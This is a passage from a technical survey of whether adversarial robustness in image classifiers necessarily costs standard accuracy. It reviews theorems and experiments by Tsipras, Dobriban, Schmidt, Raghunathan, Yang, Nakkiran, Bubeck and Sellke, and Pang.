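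An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from each weak feature when the label is +1. This moves the centres from +0.1 to −0.1, where they would be if the label were −1. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature, x₁, is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

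Switching from the weak features to the strong one thus lowers standard accuracy by almost five points and raises robust accuracy by almost 95. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do well on both measures, even if it combines the features.

### A ceiling for every classifier

Their theorem applies whenever the budget ε is at least 2η. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

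$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Each point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

The proof needs only the attacker described above, who shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label. Say that the weak features point to +1 if their centres are at +η and to −1 if they are at −η. For any input, attacked or not, the strong feature and the weak ones point either to the same label or to different labels. Let A be the probability that the classifier chooses the opposite label when they agree, and let B be the probability that it chooses the strong feature's label when they disagree.

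On unaltered data, the weak features always point to the true label. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, and the classifier is then wrong with probability A. Otherwise the strong feature is misleading, and the classifier is wrong if it sides with it. So

$$\text{standard error}=pA+(1-p)B$$

Under the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label. With probability p the strong feature is right, and the classifier is right only if it sides with it. Otherwise every feature points the wrong way, and the classifier is right only if it contradicts them all:

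$$\text{accuracy under attack}=pB+(1-p)A$$

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives pB plus p²A/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, this product is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. The standard error is at most δ, so the accuracy under attack is at most pδ/(1 − p).

The factor of 19 arises because the strong and weak features disagree on 5% of unaltered inputs but on 95% of attacked ones. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements, since a fifth of 5% is its entire 1% error. Under attack, a fifth of 95% limits its accuracy to 19%.

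This argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works. A and B are well defined for a deep network, a lookup table and even a rule that nobody could compute. The argument doesn't involve a training set either, so more data cannot help.

Later papers sometimes describe the result as narrower than it is. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, write that the two goals conflict "over all linear classifiers", and *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) presents the example through a linear classifier. The confusion may come from a second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns the soft-margin support vector machine, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier. If η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training of this classifier gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust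 accuracy, while adversarial training gives p on both. The theorem shows that a learner needs adversarial training to find the robust classifier, even with unlimited data.

Because the ceiling applies to all classifiers, the loss of about five points in this task is inherent. If the ceiling applied only to linear classifiers, a larger model might exceed it.

### How the loss depends on the budget, class balance and sample size

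Theorists can calculate how the loss of accuracy changes as the attacker gets stronger when the data consist entirely of Gaussian clouds. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies two round clouds centred at μ and −μ, with a share π of the points in the positive class. The attacker can move each point by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, which is smaller than the distance ‖μ‖ from each centre to the midpoint.

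The most accurate classifier for unaltered points measures how far a point lies along the line through the two centres and answers "positive" beyond a threshold. Dobriban and colleagues proved that a classifier of the same form, with a different threshold, is also the most robust one possible:

$$t_{\text{standard}}=\frac{q}{2\|\mu\|}\qquad t_{\text{robust}}=\frac{q}{2(\|\mu\|-\varepsilon)}\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

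An attacker can push every point a distance ε towards the other cloud, so classifying attacked points is like classifying two clouds whose centres are each ε closer to the midpoint. It was harder to prove that no curved boundary does better than a flat one. Dobriban and colleagues did this using the known fact that, among all regions containing a given share of a Gaussian cloud, a half-space gains the least when it expands by ε in every direction.

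If the classes are equally common, q is zero and so are both thresholds. The same classifier is then best on both measures, and robustness requires no loss of standard accuracy at any budget below ‖μ‖. If one class is rarer, the thresholds differ and a loss is unavoidable. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖ = 1 and 20% of the points in the positive class. Their formulas give these values:

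| Budget ε | Threshold of the most robust classifier | Its standard accuracy | Its robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the most accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.77 | 80.8% | 80.0% | 72.8% |

The most robust classifier loses less than half a percentage point of standard accuracy at a budget of 0.25, but eight points at 0.75. The loss is entirely in the rare positive class. At a budget of 0.5, the most robust classifier recognizes only 35% of unaltered positive examples, while the most accurate one recognizes 62%. At 0.75, the most robust classifier is hardly better than always answering "negative", which is right 80% of the time.

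The effect can be more abrupt with three classes. Dobriban and colleagues place three clouds of points in a row, one for each class, with 30% of the points in the middle cloud and 35% in each of the others. A classifier that never predicts the middle class is then more robust than the Bayes-optimal one. The best robust classifier can also change suddenly after a tiny change in the task.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out a similar curve for a task in which the answer is a number. The number y is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, with true weights θ₀, plus random noise. A linear predictor with weights θ makes some error on each input, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can always increase that error by the same amount:

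$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|y-\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle\big|=\big|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle\big|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$$

Large weights therefore help the attacker. Javanmard and colleagues proved that every optimal compromise between error on unaltered inputs and error under attack divides all the true weights by the same number, 1 + γ, and they give equations for γ. In their plotted example, the budget is 0.5 and the noise is as strong as the signal. Solving the equations for this case shows that the most robust predictor keeps about 52% of each weight. Its squared error on unaltered inputs is 23% above the minimum, while its squared error under attack is 14% lower than with the true weights. With a budget of 0.25, the error on unaltered inputs is only 5% above the minimum, and with 0.1 it is less than 1% above. As in the classification task, the loss of accuracy shrinks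 faster than the budget.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, cite this work for limits on the accuracy that any algorithm can achieve. The exact curve holds for every algorithm that produces a linear predictor, however much data it has, but a nonlinear predictor might do better. But no predictor can have both the lowest standard error and the lowest adversarial error, because in this task the true weights give the lowest standard error of any predictor, and shrinking them lowers the adversarial error.

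Javanmard and colleagues also calculated the effect of limited training data. With fewer training examples than weights, moderate adversarial training lowers the standard error, probably because smaller weights also reduce the influence of noise in the training set. This benefit shrinks as the number of examples grows. With ten examples per weight, the standard error barely changes at small budgets and then climbs. Tsipras and colleagues had found the same shift from benefit to harm in neural networks trained on growing subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the regression task, adversarial training with unlimited data reaches the optimal curve but does not go beyond it, so no equally robust linear predictor can avoid whatever loss remains.

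*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends this to models that learn a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. It proves that the trade-off remains even after training on infinitely many tasks, with infinitely many examples of each. One example is enough for ordinary prediction to get within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, but robust prediction needs a number of examples proportional to √d, similar to what Schmidt and colleagues found for ordinary training sets.

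### When the attack changes the right answer

All of these results assume that the original label is still correct after the attack. This is far from obvious in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose the label is +1 and the attacker shifts the weak features. A typical attacked input then has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.1. An unaltered input with these features would have the label −1 with odds of more than a million to one. Someone who saw only this input and didn't know about the attack would be right to answer −1.

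*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) makes this kind of objection, noting that the trade-off depends on which altered inputs count as valid adversarial examples. If an altered input counted only when its original label was still the more probable one, nearly all the attacks in this task would be invalid and most of the trade-off would disappear.

The usual assumption is easier to defend for photographs and small budgets, because people decide what the right label is. In the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, a dog that the network had learned to call a cat still looked like a dog to people. But an attacker with a larger budget can change what people see in the image.

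Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, a change within the budget that makes a handwritten 3 look like a 5 to people while the classifier still labels it "3". If the budget is large enough to allow such changes, a classifier whose label never changes within the budget misclassifies some of the images.

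Their automated attack starts with an MNIST digit and searches the images of other digits, slightly rotated or shifted, for the one nearest to it. It then changes the original towards that image as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people labelled a mixture of edited and unedited digits, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the results under an ℓ∞ budget were:

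| Budget | Automated edits that changed the label | Handmade edits that changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Researchers commonly use a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, and Tsipras and colleagues had trained networks with it. At least a fifth of the digits in the study could become a different digit within that budget.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, no change within a budget of 0.4 could move the network's answer away from the test label. On the 100 automated edits at this budget, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the handmade edits, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The guaranteed label was therefore wrong for many of these images, even though the proof was valid.

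Robust training made this kind of error more common. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the automated edits at a budget of 0.3 that had changed the human label, while Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network agreed on none. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with a range of budgets, those with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those with a budget below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

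Standard accuracy doesn't measure any of this, because the MNIST test set contains only tidy, centred digits and no 3 that somebody has edited into a 5. A network can score highly on these images by using features that are even more stable than the digit itself. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as one such feature. It helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and resists changes of up to 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. Their results therefore identify a separate drawback of robust training, which standard and robust accuracy don't measure, rather than explaining why standard accuracy falls.

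Avoiding the trade-off by choosing a better measure of distance is difficult. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all the images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the original task. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) constructs tasks in which the best robust classifier and the best standard classifier differ drastically, and concludes that the demand for robustness should instead adapt to how far apart the classes are in the data.

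The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is much smaller than the MNIST ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers on CIFAR-10, and they warn that networks trained to resist 32/255 may ignore changes that matter. They also mention a perturbation of 16/255 that makes an ImageNet cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is one of the ImageNet classes. None of these examples shows that 8/255 is too large, so changed labels probably don't explain most of the accuracy that CIFAR-10 networks lose at that budget.

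### Whether photographs satisfy the assumptions

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues depends on the strong feature being wrong 5% of the time. If it were always right, a classifier that used it alone would have 100% accuracy with and without an attack. The forced loss is roughly 1 − p, the error that remains when a classifier uses only features that the attacker cannot reverse. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assumed no classifier on their task has more than 99% accuracy both with and without an attack.

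The theorem therefore refutes the idea that, with enough data, the most accurate classifier would always be robust too. It doesn't show that robustness requires a loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 or any other particular dataset. Proving that would require showing that some photographs are ambiguous from their robust features alone but can be classified with the help of non-robust ones. A trained network can't show this, because its robust accuracy is only a lower bound on the accuracy that robust features allow.

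People seem to be a counterexample, because they recognize photographs accurately and a change of 8/255 hardly affects them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may still depend on non-robust features and lose accuracy without them.

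The reply about benchmarks is consistent with an inherent loss but is weak evidence for one. People may also score lower because they lose concentration, or because they never learned to distinguish some of the classes. The other reply is plausible, and experiments by Ilyas and colleagues support it. But if a perfect classifier exists and our networks fail to find it, the loss is not inherent to the task.

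The Gaussian results rest on different assumptions. In the two-class task of Dobriban and colleagues, the clouds overlap and one class is rarer than the other. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so it lacks this cause of accuracy loss, though the cause may well matter in medical or security data, where the class of interest is often rare. CIFAR-10 images also don't form round clouds, and Yang and colleagues found that the classes are well separated. The regression result of Javanmard and colleagues depends on squared error, which counts every small shift in the output, whereas in classification a shift matters only if it changes the label.

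More recent theory covers broad families of distributions instead of these specific ones. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) describes the conflict geometrically. Suppose one label is more probable in a narrow region and the other is more probable all around it. A classifier can ignore the narrow region and misclassify the points in it, or it can give the region its more probable label and leave every point near its edges open to attack. The alternating strips in the TRADES paper are an extreme case because the whole task consists of such regions.

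Zhang, Peng and Yang used this choice to calculate how far the best possible robust error must exceed the best possible standard error in the worst case over a family of distributions, even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. The excess grows in proportion to the attack radius r if the labels change cleanly at the boundary, but with a more irregular boundary it can grow like a fractional power such as r^(3/4), which is much larger when r is small. A particular dataset may be far from the worst case. The same paper cites earlier work by Javanmard and Mehrabi showing that the trade-off can almost vanish if the data have a simple underlying low-dimensional structure. Photographs probably have some structure of this kind, since most arrangements of 3,072 colour values look like static.

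Morris and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much the most robust classifier has to differ from the most accurate one, the Bayes-optimal classifier. They considered two classes with continuous, well-behaved densities and allowed classifiers of any complexity. For a perturbation budget ε, the decision boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a distance Cε of the Bayes-optimal boundary if that boundary is smooth, and within C√ε if it has corners. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because their strong feature takes only two values and so has no continuous density. The bound implies that on well-behaved tasks the most robust classifier approaches the most accurate one as ε shrinks. But C depends on the distribution and typically grows with the number of dimensions, and nobody knows its value for photographs, so we can't use the result to judge whether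 a budget of 8/255 is small enough to keep the two classifiers close.

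## Proofs and measurements that trace the loss to limited data or models

Adversarial training can reduce a network's standard accuracy even on a task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. The developer has to find that classifier with a limited number of examples, a network of limited size, and a loss function that only approximates the intended goal. Researchers have blamed each of these limits for the drop in accuracy on photographs. If they are right, the drop results from these limits and is not inherent to the task.

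### Too few labelled examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in their Gaussian task, one labelled example is enough for high standard accuracy, but robustness takes on the order of ε²√d examples. The two classes are clouds of points centred at θ and −θ. A typical coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, but the noise in each coordinate has a variance of about √d, so one example reveals very little about any single coordinate of θ.

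The learner estimates θ from n examples. The attacker then subtracts this estimate from every point labelled +1 and adds it to every point labelled −1. Given what the learner knows, the two classes now look exactly alike, so any classifier it chooses will be wrong about half the time. The attack works only if every coordinate of the estimate is within the budget. The best estimate starts near zero and grows as evidence accumulates, with a typical coordinate of about

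$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sqrt d+n}}$$

This exceeds a small budget ε once n passes about ε²√d, so the attacker can no longer cancel what the learner has learned.

Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of the same data shortage in experiments on real images. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did.

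These results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why standard accuracy falls. To explain the fall, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, used a task in which the right answer is the nearest whole number to the input, so a graph of the answers looks like a staircase. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to either side of one. An attacker can move an input only from a whole number to one of these nearby points, which have the same answer, so the staircase is both accurate and robust.

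With 40 training examples, ordinary training finds a straight line, which is exactly right at the whole numbers and nearly right beside them. Adversarial training has to produce a flat step around every training example, which makes the curve more complicated and causes large errors at whole numbers missing from the training set. With 25,000 examples, no whole number is missing, and the adversarially trained curve is more accurate than the ordinary one. If the right answer is the same for all inputs, the robust solution is a flat line, and adversarial training helps at every sample size. The training problem is convex, so the extra error with few examples can't come from the optimizer failing to find the best solution.

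On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added training images, and they extrapolated that enough images would close it. Tsipras and colleagues had found that the gap widened in a similar experiment. Both experiments stopped at the 50,000 training images that CIFAR-10 provides, so the disagreement must come from the budget, the network or the training settings. The two groups also disagreed about MNIST. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the standard error there, which they attribute to a different initialization that made training work better. Because the curves are so sensitive to the set-up, it is risky to extrapolate them beyond 50,000 images.

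### How a correctly labelled example can do harm

Extra examples can make a predictor worse even when their labels are correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain this using a linear example with three inputs. The right answer is always the first input plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The inputs are independent and average zero, and the second has five times the variance of the first. An attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to the three inputs of any example, which leaves the right answer unchanged.

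The training set is the single point (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adversarial training adds the altered point (1, 1, 0), whose answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second has moved away from it, and mistakes in the second weight matter more because that input varies more. The paper's formulas give the following squared errors, with the variance of the first input set to 1:

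| Training | Weights | Error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | at least 2 |
| With the altered example | (½, ½, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robust self-training | (⅚, ⅙, 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The harm arises because the learning method favors small weights without accounting for how much each input varies. If all inputs varied equally, the altered example could only help. It would also be harmless if the examples covered every direction, as they do with enough data.

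The last row of the table shows the remedy, robust self-training. This method trains an ordinary predictor on the labelled examples, uses it to label many unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust predictor on both sets. In this example, the robust predictor must fit the labelled point and be unaffected by the attacker's change. Of the weights that meet both conditions, training selects those that agree best with the ordinary predictor on the unlabelled inputs. Raising the second weight would change those predictions a lot, so most of the increase goes to the first. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary predictor. Its error under attack equals its standard error, the lowest value possible for a predictor with that standard error.

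*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that about √d unlabelled examples can make up for the missing labelled ones in the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues.

Neural networks get only part of this benefit. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, adding 500,000 unlabelled images in some runs, and tested them with a 20-step gradient attack:

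| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised standard and robust accuracy for both methods. They also raised the ordinary network's standard accuracy to 96.4%, so methods that used the extra images should be compared with that figure. With this comparison, the unlabelled images reduced the loss of standard accuracy from 7.9 to 4.6 points with PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 points with TRADES. About two-fifths of the loss was therefore due to a shortage of images that could be fixed without new labels. More images might or might not eliminate the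 rest.

The loss also depends on what the attacker can do. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the images, adversarial training didn't lower standard accuracy (95.0%, against 94.6% for ordinary training), and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### How far apart the classes are

More data can remove the whole loss only if an accurate and robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues tried to establish this for real images by measuring distances. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. An attacker with a budget of at most r then can't bring inputs from two classes together. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found between images with different labels, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

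| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

All of these distances exceed 2ε, though Yang and colleagues had to leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

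They then proved that every r-separated distribution has a classifier with 100% standard and robust accuracy. The classifier assigns an input to the class whose nearest possible member is closest. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. Moving it by up to r changes each distance by at most r, so its own class remains at least as close as the others. With CIFAR-10's figures, an attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other. The distances change gradually as the input moves, a property called local Lipschitz continuity, so a robust classifier's outputs don't need to change abruptly near the data.

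Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They acknowledge that they measured only the images in a dataset, but argue that nearly identical images from different classes must at least be too rare to appear in the test sets.

The measurement doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a dataset with a proven trade-off would give the same result. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, each of the 900 weak features has a standard deviation of 1. Among 50,000 points drawn from that task, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by about 3 or more in at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.2. The sample would look very well separated, even though robustness lowers standard accuracy by almost five points. When inputs have hundreds of noisy dimensions, the points in a finite sample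 are nearly always far apart, whether or not the classes overlap.

MNIST shows the same problem with real images. At a budget of 0.3, its digits pass the test, since 0.737 is more than twice the budget. But Tramèr and colleagues edited digits within that budget and found that people gave at least a fifth of them a different label. The edited digits are plausible images that happen not to be in the dataset.

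The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires a budget of at least twice η, the distance of each weak feature's mean from zero. In reply, Yang and colleagues also say that real budgets are far smaller than the separation between classes. But the theorem depends on whether the attacker can reverse individual features that help predict the label, not on how far apart the classes are. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs contain such features, which an attacker can reverse with an ordinary budget.

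### What the gap between training and test images shows

If good classifiers exist, something must be stopping networks from learning them. Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on training and test images to find out what. In the table, the last column is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images:

| Dataset | Training | Standard accuracy, training images | Standard accuracy, test images | Robustness gap |
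|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.84% | 83.51% | 49.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 42.65 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 97.72% | 93.47% | −0.46 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial (PGD) | 96.22% | 90.33% | 8.23 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training hardly affects accuracy on the training images, so almost all of the ten-point loss comes from poorer generalization to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the standard accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 on CIFAR-10 from 85.55% to 86.43% and its robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. The same method improved more on SVHN, where dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% standard accuracy on SVHN.

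A simple regularizer that improves both standard and robust accuracy is good evidence that part of the loss was avoidable. The generalization gap is weaker evidence. A large enough network can memorize its training images, including ones it could only guess at if they were new, so it would show a gap even on a task where robustness inherently lowers accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues also cite perfect training accuracy as evidence that networks are expressive enough for an accurate robust solution, but fitting 50,000 images is much easier than representing a rule that works on all photographs.

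*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which studies networks whose outputs provably change slowly with the input, reaches the same view as Yang and colleagues. It concludes that robust classifiers that generalize well exist but are hard to learn, and that the amount of training data matters greatly.

### Classifiers that are too simple

Enough data doesn't help if training can't reach a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks where this is the only obstacle. In the first, every input coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the label with a probability of 51%. With 40,000 coordinates, their sum averages 800 on the label's side of zero and has a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ½ can shift the sum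 by 20,000, more than enough to reverse its sign.

Every linear classifier has some version of this weakness. Nakkiran proved that, among those that add up a chosen set of coordinates, using more coordinates makes the classifier both more accurate and easier to attack. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding undoes the attack, so robust accuracy equals standard accuracy. The trade-off therefore comes entirely from the restriction to linear classifiers.

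Schmidt and colleagues had studied how much data nearly the same task requires. They proved that a linear classifier needs many more examples to become robust, while a classifier that first rounds its inputs needs only one example. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so they added a rounding layer to an MNIST network, which then needed far fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values span the whole range. A design change can therefore reduce the amount of data needed, but it has to suit the images, and nobody has found an equally simple one for photographs.

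Nakkiran's second task shows that more effort won't always remove a contingent loss. The input is a string of random bits plus one extra number that reveals the label. A classifier that reads the number is always right, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to work out the label from the bits, which takes any program exponential time. A perfectly accurate and robust rule exists, so no accuracy loss is inherent by the definition used here, but nobody could run the rule on long strings. Classifying photographs is unlikely to be this hard, because people do it quickly and robustly.

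### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned the idea that robust models must be larger into a formula. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant of a function, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Then, up to logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the noise,

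$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model needs about n parameters to fit n examples of dimension d, but at that size its output changes steeply with the input, at a rate of around √d. Keeping that rate from growing with d takes about nd parameters.

In many dimensions, any single function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most inputs if their distribution has a property called isoperimetry, as Gaussian distributions and spheres do. The chance that such a function matches all n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them can be expected to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

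A model that is too small therefore cannot both fit the data closely and be smooth. In what they call a highly speculative discussion, Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with Mądry's experiments on MNIST. Robust accuracy in those experiments jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If that smaller number, the effective dimension, is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a smooth, close fit needs 1 to 10 million parameters, which roughly matches the experiments.

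Bubeck and Sellke predicted that good robust models for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks people were training robustly in 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion. The prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they assumed to be around 2,000, about a hundredth of the 200,000 values in an image. They also mention a published estimate of about 40. Multiplying 40 by ImageNet's 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, which was within the range of networks at the time. The law alone therefore can't show whether ImageNet networks were too small.

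The law of robustness also concerns fitting the training data, including its noise, rather than accuracy on new images, and it measures distance in the ℓ2 norm. A developer can avoid its conclusion by stopping training before the network starts to fit noise, and Bubeck and Sellke connect this with the benefits of early stopping that Rice, Wong and Kolter had found. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) weakens the requirement further, finding that on general distributions a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, without the factor of d. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended the law from squared error to a broad family of losses that includes the common ones for classification.

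### A training target that no accurate model can meet

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the loss function. Suppose a blurred photograph has a 70% probability of being a cat and a 30% probability of being a dog. Ordinary training rewards a network most for giving these probabilities. Adversarial training also rewards it for giving 70% and 30% on every altered version within the perturbation budget, although the true probabilities for those versions may differ slightly, say 65% and 35%. A network that always gave the true probabilities would then not have the lowest adversarial loss, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training therefore pushes the network towards outputs that vary too little between versions of an image.

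Pang and colleagues propose comparing each output with the true probabilities at the altered image. Write p for the true probabilities, f for the network's output, and D for a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The usual objective and their replacement, called SCORE, are

$$R_{\text{usual}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}D\big(p(x),f(x')\big)\Big]\qquad R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}D\big(p(x'),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

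A network that always gives the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero, so the new objective doesn't conflict with accuracy. Nobody knows the true probabilities of an altered photograph, however, so nobody can minimize SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues instead proved that the two objectives stay close together:

$$|R_{\text{usual}}-C|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\text{usual}}+C$$

The constant C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual objective helps until it reaches C. Lowering it further forces SCORE up, because the network's predictions then change less within the budget than the true probabilities do. In a one-dimensional example with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual objective reached that value. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may explain robust overfitting.

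The bounds hold for true distance measures, but the usual training loss isn't one. Pang and colleagues therefore replaced it with squared error, which the theory covers with a small extension. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and no extra data, this change and a limit on very small losses raised TRADES's standard accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. With a larger network and a million generated images, standard accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.61% and robust accuracy from 60.73% to 61.04%.

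Most of the second gain depended on β, the weight TRADES puts on robustness. With squared error and β = 6, the larger network had a standard accuracy of 86.64%. Lowering β to 3 raised it to 88.60% with almost no effect on robust accuracy. The plain distance measures that fit the theory most directly generally trained worse than the usual loss function. The experiments show that a different loss function can recover some standard accuracy, but they are only indirect evidence that the conflict in the definition caused the drop in accuracy.

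The redefinition also can't rule out an inherent loss. When Pang and colleagues test their networks, they count correct labels in the usual way and assume that the most probable label never changes within the budget. Under that assumption, the Bayes-optimal classifier is also the most robust one. The assumption fails in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where attacked inputs look much more like members of the other class. Pang and colleagues themselves expect some trade-off to remain whenever training data are limited.

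Wang and colleagues also think that adversarial training enforces too much invariance, and they traced part of the excess to images near the decision boundary. They selected the CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack can flip with only a tenth of the perturbation budget. When they attacked just these images more gently during training, standard accuracy improved and robust accuracy hardly changed. Attacking the remaining images more gently severely weakened robustness.

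### Unrestricted classifiers and small budgets

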